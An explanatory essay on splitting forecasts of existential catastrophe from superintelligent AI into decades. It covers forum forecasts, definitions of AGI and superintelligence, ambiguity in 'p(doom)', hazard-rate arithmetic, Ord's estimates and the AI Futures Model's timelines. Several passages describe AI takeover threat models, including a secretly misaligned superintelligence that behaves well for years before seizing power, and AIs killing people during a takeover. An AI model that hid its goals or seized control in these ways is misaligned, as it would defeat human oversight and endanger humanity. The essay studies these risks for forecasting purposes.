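# Estimating the probability of existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI, decade by decade

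## What is being estimated

An existential catastrophe is an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Many people who study artificial intelligence think that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, could cause one. They usually give a single probability for the century, or for no stated period, which doesn't show when they expect the danger. If two forecasters both answer 25%, one may expect a dangerous 2030s followed by safety, while the other expects the danger to grow slowly until 2100. Splitting the total by decade shows this difference, but the split is only meaningful once the forecaster has specified which event they are counting and how to date it.

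In 2020, staff of the research organisation Ought set up a thread on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI risk, where each participant drew a curve showing when they expected an existential catastrophe from any cause. Any probability they did not place before 2120 went into a single bin that covered both later dates and "never".

One participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 8% for the 2030s, 11% for the 2040s, 6% for the rest of the century and 25.6% for the century as a whole. Nearly all of this was risk from a superintelligence that humans had failed to control. The participant expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level in all areas) around 2030, give or take five years, and superintelligence within four years after that. The 2040s got a higher figure than the 2030s, even though superintelligence was most likely to appear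 in the 2030s, partly because the timing was uncertain. A superintelligence would also need time to acquire the techniques or technologies to wipe out humanity or lock it out of power, and it might cooperate for years before turning on people (a "delayed treacherous turn" in the forum's terminology). The participant thought most of the danger would be over later in the century, because a superintelligence in firm control of civilisation would keep other dangerous technologies in check.

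The stated parts add up to 25, not 25.6. The missing 0.6 may be rounding or a small risk in the 2020s. It is also unclear which part includes the 2050s, because the participant wrote of being out of most of the danger "once past the 50's" and put 6% on what remained. If the 6% begins in 2060, the 2050s get at most 0.6%, while the decade before gets 11% and the four decades after get 1.5% each. The participant is very unlikely to have meant that, so the 6% probably covers everything from 2050 on. The figures appear to be shares of one total, since they would combine to only 23% if each were conditional on having survived so far.

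Others in the thread built their curves more mechanically. One took an AGI timeline, multiplied it by 50% for the chance that AGI turns out to be that dangerous, and added a small background rate for nuclear war, engineered diseases and other risks. This participant said that with more thought the 50% might go up to 90% or down to 10%. Another did nearly the same but added a short, uncertain delay between AGI and the danger, and let the 50% fall over time as people learned more. When someone objected that the experts whose views informed the 50% averaged closer to 30%, this participant conceded that 40% might have been better. The same person also doubted the curve's shape, because it made the 2030s seven times as dangerous as the 2090s and it felt wrong to claim evidence that strong.

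The average of the eight forecasts put the probability of existential catastrophe before 2120 at 19.3%, with 2040 as the most dangerous year. The forecasts were not all independent. Michael Aird, whose curve served as the thread's example, wrote a companion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Forecasting thread existential risk*. In it he said that he had drawn on an earlier LessWrong thread about AI timelines and on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, and that his forecast deserved very little weight. Another participant started from Ord's estimate of one in six for the next century, lowered it slightly, and put more of the probability in the years when other people expected AGI.

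### How high the bar stands

A forecaster who multiplies an AGI timeline by 50% has to specify which definition of AGI the timeline uses, because definitions differ widely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires a system to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. AI may meet the first definition years before it meets the third. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI timelines to such differences in definition.

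Definitions of superintelligence have the same problem. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", which doesn't specify how much "greatly" is. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model of AI progress, is more specific. It requires the gap between the system and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In that model, a system that only equals the top experts everywhere is an earlier milestone, though it would already meet Rendall and his co-authors' definition of AGI.

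Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence even more strictly, as AI that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so perhaps ten times faster. Systems with one superhuman skill, such as the Go program AlphaGo, do not qualify under any of these definitions.

With a higher bar for superintelligence, the arrival date is later but the delay before the system becomes unstoppable may be shorter, since it can already outthink a whole research field when it arrives. Two people can therefore agree entirely about the course of events and still report different arrival dates and delays. No definition makes the delay zero, because physical limits and the inherent difficulty of some computations still constrain a superintelligence, which Genewein and colleagues stress is neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

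### Doom, takeover and extinction

Extinction, the narrowest of the bad outcomes, means that no humans remain. Disempowerment means that humans lose the power to decide their own future, whether or not anyone dies. An AI takeover is a disempowerment in which AI systems irreversibly gain control over humanity's future. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any outcome in which humans survive but permanently lose most of their potential. Permanent disempowerment usually counts as an existential catastrophe. A LessWrong discussion, *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, points out that permanent disempowerment fits Bostrom's definition of existential risk even where many people would not call it "doom".

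In December 2025, *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to pick the mildest of eleven outcomes that they would still call doom. The outcomes ranged from mass suffering and extinction, through an AI keeping a thousand people in a space station, to rising welfare for everyone but more inequality. About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The poll also asked for probabilities, assuming AGI arrives. The median was 15% for mass loss of life, from twelve answers, and also 15% for disempowerment without mass loss of life, from at most seven. One respondent put disempowerment without bloodshed at 60% and mass death far lower, so this person's "probability of doom" is high or low depending on whether doom includes disempowerment. The sample is too small and self-selected to predict what AI will do, but it shows that people use "doom" in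 incompatible ways.

The usual shorthand for the probability of such a catastrophe is "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a press account from September 2026, lists figures of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton. It gives no date or definition for any of them, and notes that some people mean extinction while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Statements about the next ten years, like those that prompted the article, at least have a deadline. Isaac King argues in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that people who use the term talk past each other because it covers events with wildly different probabilities. He notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any time in the indefinite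 future. One commenter on King's post described people who might give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100, because they think that current language models will not lead to AGI but that whatever does will be hard to align with its developers' intentions.

A p(doom) estimate can't be divided among decades unless it has a date. A 20% chance of doom "ever" is compatible with a 1% chance before 2050, while a 20% chance by 2040 falls entirely within the next decade and a half. Leaving doom undefined is just as serious a problem, and we can roughly estimate how much it matters because one researcher has estimated how often takeover leads to extinction.

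In autumn 2025, Ryan Greenblatt published his guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of the people then living to die, and he puts the chance of literal extinction at about 25%. The extinction figure covers deaths that the takeover causes within 300 years. It excludes people who choose, with full information, to upload their minds into computers or to stop existing. "Death" includes being rewired against one's will into someone very different.

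Greenblatt starts from the case where AIs hold all the power and have no reason to spare anyone. Everybody would then die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion that boils the oceans or takes the Earth apart for material. He estimates that sparing people would probably slow the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a faint wish to keep humans alive could be enough. He thinks such a wish is about 85% likely and puts the chance that it fails to help at about 20%, for instance because the AIs are impatient or are racing one another. After some adjustments, he arrives at 15% for extinction through industrial expansion. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want people dead, and a 5% chance that killing during the takeover wipes out humanity if expansion has not. Together these put the probability of extinction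 at roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about a third of people to die, which brings the expected death toll to about half of all people.

These estimates are products of several guesses, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort. The weakest guess may be the chance that AIs would care even a little about humans, which a commenter who accepted the structure of the argument would not put above 10% to 15%. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects instead to the middling outcomes. He argues that humans who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, so the AI would either lose or have to exterminate them, and that societies under attack tend to hold until their defences fail and then collapse completely. He expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over. A comment on the LessWrong post *But why would the AI kill us?* gives an estimate close to Greenblatt's, with billions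 of deaths "more like a 50% than a 99% chance".

If AI causes extinction only through takeover, and the chance of extinction given takeover is Greenblatt's 25%, then a p(doom) of 20% that refers to takeover implies a 5% chance of extinction. If the 20% refers to extinction, it implies an 80% chance of takeover. The two readings differ by a factor of four for both outcomes, even before accounting for timing. Even the same forecasters can give inconsistent figures when the wording changes. A participant in the 2020 thread found that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put about 7% on AI killing more than 95% of people by 2100, but on another question they put existential risk from all causes at 2%.

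### Which day to write down

An existential catastrophe through AI takeover could be dated to the day people can no longer prevent it, the day the AI visibly takes control, the day people die in great numbers, or the day the last person dies. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo argued for using the earliest of these, the point of no return, because someone choosing a career to reduce the risk needs to know when it will be too late to help, which may be years before any AI visibly takes control.

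Kokotajlo gave examples of how the time to prevent a catastrophe could pass before the catastrophe happens. In one, a superhuman AI is still in a sealed environment, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals are about to build and release their own. In another, many weaker AIs have spread through the economy, capabilities are advancing faster than safety work, and so much money depends on the AIs that slowing down is politically impossible. In a third, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, which has damaged public reasoning so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. Ord, whom Kokotajlo quotes, made a similar argument about existential risk in general, with climate change as his example of a harm that comes long after the time to act.

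Dating catastrophe by the point of no return also makes it easier to split a total probability into decades, because the calculation doesn't depend on the dispute between Greenblatt and Levin about how many people die, or on Greenblatt's allowance of 300 years for extinction. If a forecaster gives 40% to a takeover in the 2030s and nothing afterwards, dating by the point of no return puts the whole 40% in the 2030s or earlier. Dating by extinction leaves only 10% to distribute, on Greenblatt's figure, and it could fall anywhere up to the 2330s.

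Nobody can observe the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent the catastrophe. Suppose a system is superintelligent and secretly misaligned in 2031, behaves well for thirteen years and seizes power in 2044. The visible takeover belongs to the 2040s, but the point of no return depends on how long people could still have stopped the system. If nothing available in 2031 could have exposed or contained it, the date is 2031. If engineers could have discovered the deception and shut the system down until 2038, when it had copies in too many data centres, the catastrophe belongs to the 2030s. If cutting the power would still have worked on the eve of the attack, the date is 2044. Secret misalignment is therefore dangerous from the start but does not by itself settle the outcome. People living in 2040 could not tell which of these histories they were in, so the visible takeover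 is a better date for settling a bet, though a worse one for planning.

Participants in the 2020 thread chose for themselves whether to date a catastrophe by the point of no return or by the act itself, and they chose differently. The participant who multiplied an AGI timeline by 50% said explicitly that the date was when it became too late. The participant who gave 11% for the 2040s had moved risk into that decade partly to allow for a delayed betrayal, which suggests dating by the act. If that forecast were dated by the point of no return, some of the 11% would probably move to the 2030s. The group's average, which peaks in 2040, mixes the two conventions.

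A voluntary handover of power to AI is harder to date because it involves no visible takeover and perhaps no deaths. Suppose governments and companies pass more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems decide better, and by 2041 nobody could take the power back. If this is a catastrophe, it dates from 2041, the point of no return, but the date doesn't settle whether it is one.

If people knowingly give AI systems control that humans cannot take back, and the systems go on serving what people value, humanity keeps its potential. This is a takeover in the plain sense, but not an existential catastrophe. Greenblatt would not count it as a takeover if the AIs gained their power by payment or trade and largely kept their side of the bargain. If the systems won people's trust by hiding what they wanted, then used their power to ruin humanity's prospects, the result is an existential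 catastrophe dated 2041 or earlier. An AI that keeps everyone healthy and rich but forbids them to settle space falls between these cases. Most respondents in the December 2025 poll would not call that doom, but someone who thinks most of humanity's potential lies beyond Earth would call it an existential catastrophe. Refining the dating rule will not resolve that disagreement.

Control could also slip away over many years, as Kokotajlo allows at the end of his essay, and may already have begun to. In that case, any single date is an approximation. This matters less for decades than for years, but a loss of control that stretches from 2036 to 2044 still spans two decades, and a forecaster can reasonably divide its probability between them.

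### The parts of an estimate

Once the event and its date are defined, an estimate has four parts. The first is the forecaster's probabilities for when superintelligence will arrive, including the probability that it never will. The second is the delay between its arrival and the point of no return, in the cases that end in catastrophe. This delay can be anywhere from zero to decades. In Kokotajlo's examples with weaker AI it is negative, because the catastrophe can no longer be prevented by the time superintelligence exists.

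Conditional risk is the probability that superintelligence leads to catastrophe, given that it arrives at a stated time. People often confuse it with total risk. A participant in the 2020 thread cited Ord as giving a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century, but 20% if the transition to advanced AI occurs. The two figures are consistent if that transition has about an even chance of occurring by 2100.

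Residual risk is the danger that continues after humanity has survived the arrival of superintelligence. Some of the 6% that the first participant left for the later decades was residual risk, from runaway nanotechnology or unforeseen inventions. The small background rate that another participant added for nuclear war and engineered diseases doesn't count, because those dangers exist whether or not superintelligence arrives.

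## From a century total to decades

A forecaster who puts 11% on catastrophe in the 2040s could mean the chance as seen from today, or the chance if humanity reaches 2040 without one. These two probabilities differ if there is any risk before 2040, so a calculation that switches between them gives the wrong total.

### Four quantities

The cumulative probability is the probability that the catastrophe has happened by a given date, so it never falls as the date moves later. Its increase over a decade is the decade contribution, which is the unconditional probability that the catastrophe happens in that decade. Dividing the contribution by the probability that the catastrophe has not happened by the start of the decade gives the conditional probability, which is the risk that people alive at the start of the decade would face during it.

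The participant in the 2020 thread who expected most of the danger before mid-century gave contributions, which convert like this if we leave aside any risk in the 2020s:

| Period | Contribution | Chance of reaching it safely | Conditional probability | Average hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030s | 8% | 100% | 8/100 = 8.0% | 0.83% |
| 2040s | 11% | 92% | 11/92 = 12.0% | 1.27% |
| 2050–2099 | 6% | 81% | 6/81 = 7.4% | 0.15% |

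The contributions add up to 25% because an existential catastrophe can happen only once, so a history in which it happens in the 2030s cannot also be one in which it happens in the 2040s. The conditional probabilities add up to 27.4%, but that sum is not the probability of any event. To combine them, we multiply the chances of survival: 0.920 × 0.880 × 0.926 = 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of catastrophe.

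The 7.4% in the last row looks almost as bad as the 8% for the 2030s, but it covers fifty years instead of ten. The hazard rate corrects for this. It is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Engineers use the same quantity for equipment failure, and IEEE's *Hazard Function*, a reference page, defines it as h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)), where F is the cumulative probability and f is the speed at which F is rising. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and two formulas then link it to the other quantities:

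S(t) = exp(−H(t))

probability of the event by time t = 1 − S(t)

S(t) is the probability of surviving to time t. If we divide a year with hazard h into n equal pieces, the chance of surviving each piece is about 1 − h/n. The chance of surviving the whole year is then about (1 − h/n)ⁿ, which approaches the exponential e^(−h) as n increases.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a paper on regulating the pace of AI development, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.12, but the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The probability is lower because December's hazard applies only if there was no catastrophe from January to November. A cumulative hazard can be greater than one because it is not a probability. For example, a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39.

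The formula can also be inverted to get the cumulative hazard from the chance of survival, H = −ln S. In the 2020 participant's forecast, the chance of survival falls from 92% to 81% during the 2040s, so that decade's cumulative hazard is ln(92/81) = 0.127, or 1.27% a year. From 2050 to the end of the century it is ln(81/75) = 0.077, or 0.15% a year. The annual hazard after 2050 is about an eighth of what it was in the 2040s, which fits the participant's view that most of the danger would be over by then. The conditional probabilities of catastrophe, 12.0% and 7.4%, differ much less because the second period is five times as long.

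### Three splits of one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years. In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he derived this from a chance of about 50% that people create something more intelligent than humanity and a 20% risk of catastrophe if they do. He dated the catastrophe by the point of no return. His figures also allow for the precautions he expects people to take. He put the total existential risk at one in six, but would have put it at about one in three if he expected people to carry on mostly ignoring the risks.

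The 10% total could be spread across the decades in many ways. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard. The probability of survival over the century is 0.9, so the cumulative hazard is −ln 0.9 = 0.1054, or 0.01054 per decade. This gives each decade a 1.05% probability of catastrophe, conditional on none having happened earlier. Each decade's contribution to the total shrinks slightly, from 1.05% in the first decade to 0.95% in the last, because the catastrophe is increasingly likely to have already happened.

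Ord's own forecast for the arrival of transformative AI can provide a front-loaded split. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought in March 2026, he loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He put about 10% on its arrival within 3 years, 20% within 5, 50% by 2038 and 90% within 100 years. If such AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives and any catastrophe follows quickly, the 10 percentage points of risk are spread evenly over the 90 points of arrival probability, so each point of arrival probability carries a ninth of a point of risk. The table below fills the gaps between Ord's dates by interpolating on a logarithmic scale of time.

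The late-peaking split is a hypothetical for comparison. It could reflect the view of someone who thinks AI still needs several conceptual breakthroughs, which will probably take about half a century.

| Decade after the estimate | Even hazard | Front-loaded | Late-peaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.05% | 4.86% | 0.10% |
| 2nd | 1.04% | 1.77% | 0.30% |
| 3rd | 1.03% | 0.85% | 0.60% |
| 4th | 1.02% | 0.60% | 1.00% |
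| 5th | 1.00% | 0.47% | 1.50% |
| 6th | 0.99% | 0.38% | 2.00% |
| 7th | 0.98% | 0.32% | 1.90% |
| 8th | 0.97% | 0.28% | 1.30% |
| 9th | 0.96% | 0.25% | 0.80% |
| 10th | 0.95% | 0.22% | 0.50% |
| Century | 10% | 10% | 10% |

After twenty years, the cumulative probability is 2.1% with the even hazard, 6.6% with the front-loaded split and 0.4% with the late-peaking one. In the front-loaded case, the hazard rate is about twenty times as high in the first decade as in the last.

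The second decimal place is there only to make the columns add up. In a caption in *The Precipice*, quoted in Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Ord warned that each of his estimates "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". With an even hazard, raising the total across that range, from 3.3% to 30%, raises the first decade's risk from about 0.3% to 3.5%, a factor of ten. Keeping the total fixed and changing only the shape moves it from 0.1% to 4.9%, a factor of nearly fifty. That factor depends on how extreme the invented column is, but for someone planning the next ten years, uncertainty about the shape can easily matter more than uncertainty about the total. Aird was also unsure whether the 1 in 10 included deliberate misuse of AI or a slow slide into an AI-controlled future. A slow slide would probably reach its point of no return at a different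 time from a sudden seizure of power, so what the estimate includes also affects the shape.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues in 2020 that he didn't think the largest risks, AI and engineered pandemics, could really happen the following year, although they could well happen within a hundred years. His view was therefore not an even hazard, with the same risk every year, which would put about 0.1% on AI catastrophe in the first year alone.

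### Errors of conversion

Dividing a century total by ten introduces little error when the total is small. For Ord's figure, it gives 1% per decade instead of 1.05%. For a total of 75%, it gives 7.5%, whereas an even hazard means a conditional probability of 12.9% in every decade. Treating the 7.5% as a conditional probability and compounding it over ten decades gives a total of only 54%. With a total this large, an even hazard also contributes unevenly to the total, with contributions falling from 12.9 percentage points in the first decade to 3.7 in the last. Whatever the total, it is a larger mistake to treat the result of the division as evidence about when the danger comes.

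Shares of the hazard need the same care, because they can differ from shares of the probability. The AI Futures Project's worked example gives a 75% probability of catastrophe over a full-speed takeoff period, the time in which AI goes from automating AI research work to far exceeding human experts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how to verify restraint in AI development, puts three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months. If the period lasts 18 months, as in Gan's version of the scenario, the first 15 months contribute 29 percentage points of the 75% and the last three contribute 46. Those three months hold 75% of the hazard but only 61% of the probability, because the catastrophe may have happened before they begin. If the hazard were constant over the 18 months, they would contribute about 6.5 percentage points.

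A 75% estimate for a takeoff period also needs adjusting before it can serve as an estimate for a decade or a century. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which uses the same 75%, counts no hazard after the period ends. It explicitly assumes that the danger is over by then, perhaps because AI that is still under control can help align its successors. Someone who rejects that assumption has to add the later hazard, and someone who doubts that takeoff will begin this century has to multiply the estimate by the chance that it does.

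Extrapolating a short-term estimate at a constant rate can produce much larger errors. Repeating the first decade's probability from each column above for ten decades gives a century total of 39% for the front-loaded column and 1% for the late-peaking column, though both columns split the same 10%.

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* roughly estimates the risk of human extinction from superhuman AGI by looking at the record of comparable things. It gives separate figures for the first ten years after the invention, the first fifty, and the invention's whole life. For known threats such as asteroids and supernovae, the fifty-year figure is five times the ten-year figure, as expected for a steady risk. For serious defects in consumer products, the figure is 2.3% over all three periods, because a product either has the defect or doesn't. For inventions that once looked threatening,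 the estimate rises only from 3.6% over ten years to 3.9% over fifty.

Averaged over all of Freitas-Groff's comparisons, the chance of extinction is about 1.0% over ten years, 3.8% over fifty and 5.0% over the whole life of the invention. Extrapolating the 1.0% at a constant rate gives nearly 10% for a century, about twice his figure for the invention's whole life. The exact ratio means little, because the averages mix very different kinds of evidence and he asks readers not to treat them as definitive. But the comparisons show that the right way to extend a forecast to a longer period depends on the kind of risk.

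Aird (2020) compiled a database of existential risk estimates covering periods from one year to five centuries. To compare estimates of total risk, he converted them to yearly and century figures by assuming a constant rate. A risk of 0.2% a year became 18.1% a century, and John Leslie's 30% or more over five centuries became 6.9% for one. But if Leslie expected most of the danger in the first of those centuries, his figure for that century would be close to 30%. Converting at a constant rate is a reasonable way to sort a long list, but it can't show that one forecaster is more worried than another about the next hundred years.

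Estimates "by 2070" and "within 100 years" cover different periods, though people also compare them as if they were the same. If Ord's century runs from 2020 to 2120, as Aird reads it, 2070 is its midpoint, and the cumulative probability by then is 5.1% if the hazard is even, 8.5% if it is front-loaded and 3.5% if it peaks late. Someone who says 4% by 2070 could therefore agree almost entirely with someone who says 10% within 100 years.

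Periods of similar length can also cover different dates. A 2008 conference survey asked about extinction before 2100, a period of 92 years that is nearly as long as Ord's but ends two decades earlier. If the danger comes from a technology that doesn't exist yet, the end date usually matters more than the length, since the years from 2008 to 2020 contained almost none of the risk.

### When the century moves

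A forecast for "the next hundred years" covers a later period each time someone repeats it. If a decade passes with no catastrophe and a forecaster learns nothing else, an even hazard leaves a 9.0% risk over the other ninety years. Adding a new decade at the end restores exactly 10%, so the forecaster can keep giving the same estimate indefinitely. With the front-loaded split, the remaining risk is 5.14/95.14 = 5.4%, and a new final decade adds only about 0.2 points. With the late-peaking split, the remaining risk is 9.9% and the peak is ten years closer.

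In practice the forecaster would also know whether the AI had arrived. Under the front-loaded shape, 24.3 percentage points of Ord's 50% chance of arrival during the century fall in the first decade and 25.7 in the other nine. If the first decade ends without arrival, the chance of arrival in the remaining ninety years is 25.7/75.7, or 34%. With a 20% conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe is then 6.8%. If the AI arrived without a catastrophe, the remaining risk is zero, provided that no danger persists. The 5.4% is an average of the two cases, so it is right only for someone who doesn't know which one happened.

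In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord again spoke of "the next 100 years" and said that his estimates were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had moved very far. For AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction. Rounding that coarse hides any effect of starting the century four years later, so the unchanged figure is not evidence that he expected the same risk from each year.

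By 2026, Ord's view of the timing was hard to reconcile with the two parts of his old estimate. In 2020 he gave about a 50% chance to creating AI more intelligent than humanity within the century. His 2026 probabilities put 90% on transformative AI within a hundred years, and he told Wiblin (2026) in July that his median was still 2038 and that he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months. If we keep the 20% conditional risk from 2020, the century total becomes 18%, with half of the arrival probability before the end of 2038. The 18% combines statements made six years apart and shouldn't be attributed to Ord. "Transformative AI" and "AI more intelligent than humanity" are defined differently, and he may have changed his mind about the 20%. Anyone who quotes the 1 in 10 today should give its date and should not start its hundred years in 2026.

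### Where an even hazard fits

Asteroid risk comes closest to being spread evenly over time, because orbits don't depend on what people invent and one century is much like another. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the chance of being hit by an asteroid at least ten kilometres across is about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. The chance for the coming century is at most a hundredth of that, because astronomers believe they have found all four such asteroids near the Earth's orbit and have calculated that none will hit within that time. A constant rate describes the long-run average, but better information can move the estimate for a particular century far from it.

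If a hazard is constant, we can also use how long we have survived to put a likely upper limit on the risk. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion. Ord concludes that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century, assuming it has not been rising. The same reasoning tells us little about dangers from industrial technology. We have survived those for only a couple of centuries, so the equivalent limit, he said, is 50% per century. This method can't be applied to superintelligence, because we have no record of surviving alongside it.

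Unlike asteroid strikes, superintelligence arrives only once, at a date that depends on earlier progress. The hazard from it is close to zero until someone can build it, jumps when someone does, and may later fall if people keep control. The shape of the curve for AI therefore depends mainly on when the forecaster expects superintelligence to arrive. Forecasters who think arrival is equally likely in every decade could still draw a nearly flat curve, but it would be flat because they don't know the date. News of a breakthrough would move most of the probability into the next few years, whereas a flat curve for asteroids would not change.

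## When superintelligence arrives

The first of an estimate's four parts is the arrival distribution, a forecaster's probabilities for when superintelligence will arrive, if ever. Forecasters rarely publish the whole distribution. They give the mode, the most likely year, or the median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. Neither shows the right tail, the probability that arrival comes long after the median. This tail is usually much longer than the left one, because superintelligence can't arrive before today but could take centuries.

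In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, the writer Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, where AGI means AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If we read each date as the end of the year and spread the probability evenly between dates, this gives 32% for the rest of the 2020s, 29% for the 2030s and 39% for 2040 or later, including never. Someone with the same median but a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years would put 99% on the 2030s, more than three times as much as Alexander.

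On the same reading, Alexander's most likely year is 2027, seven years before his median. The press has confused these two numbers. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, took its date from a most likely year rather than a median. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. In the 2026 AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that almost everyone on the team saw 2027 as the most likely year or close to it.

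In January 2026, newspapers reported that AI Futures Project's forecasters had pushed back their predicted date for AI destroying the world. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian version of a Guardian article, gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that such articles compared an old mode (the most likely date) with a new model's output when every input is set to its median. That output can differ from both the mode and the median date. The inputs were also Lifland's, not Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

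A median arrival date can also be misread if it leaves out the possibility that superintelligence never arrives. Someone who says "around 2040, if it happens at all" may be giving a median of this kind. If they put a 30% probability on "never", their chance of arrival by 2040 is half of the remaining 70%, or 35%. Someone who puts more than 50% on "never" has no median date when those cases are included.

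### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Model simulates research at the leading AI company. It tracks "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted upwards when better software makes the same ability possible with less computing power. The AI Futures Project divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the company's whole coding staff. The original version forecasts its arrival using estimates from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a coding task can be, in human working time, before AI systems fail at it too often. This "time horizon" has grown exponentially. The forecasters guess how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, then extend the trend to find when AI systems would reach it.

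They then adjust the trend in three ways. Growth in chips, investment and staff may slow, which would delay the date, while AI's help with AI research brings it forward. The third adjustment is more theoretical. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and steady doubling never reaches infinity, so the team thinks growth must eventually become faster than exponential.

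In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the judgement that goes into choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes all human researchers unnecessary. In the model, an AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces the human researchers whose taste is worse than its own. The average taste at the company therefore rises slowly at first, then quickly. Multiplying taste by the rate at which the company can run experiments gives its research effort, R. Software efficiency, E, then grows according to

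dE/dt = E^(1−β) × R

Dividing both sides by E gives a percentage growth rate of R/E^β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 1, a company whose software had become ten times as efficient would need ten times the research effort to keep improving it at the same percentage rate.

The third stage is the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself without human help. The model tracks two general milestones here. The first is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the team's term for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the second is superintelligence. Better taste speeds up research while harder problems slow it down, and the date of superintelligence depends heavily on which effect is stronger. With Lifland's median settings from December 2025, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last if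 taste were the only thing improving. In 38% of simulations, though, the doublings got faster. In the slower simulations, superintelligence may not arrive until more computing power is available.

The team runs the model many times, drawing the settings from each forecaster's own uncertainty about the inputs, and the resulting dates form a distribution. The AI Futures Project told a reader that this distribution has a long tail of late dates partly because growth in computing power and human labour slows over time in the model. If AI hasn't reached a milestone before this slowdown, each later year brings less progress towards it.

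The forecasters adjust the model's output. Lifland's January 2026 forecast put automated coding about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. It put expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

### The revisions of 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland changed their forecasts several times within a year, and they didn't always lead with the same milestone.

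| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| January 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | Around 2030 |
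| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December 2025 model had first moved the dates later. With Lifland's median settings, it predicted superhuman coding about five years later than the team's April 2025 model had. Most of the change came from corrections to the model, and only a small part from new evidence about AI. About two of the five years came from a smaller estimated speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns in software research and contained a bug. New parameter estimates, slower expected growth in computing and staff, and a limit on computing power for experiments added about a year each.

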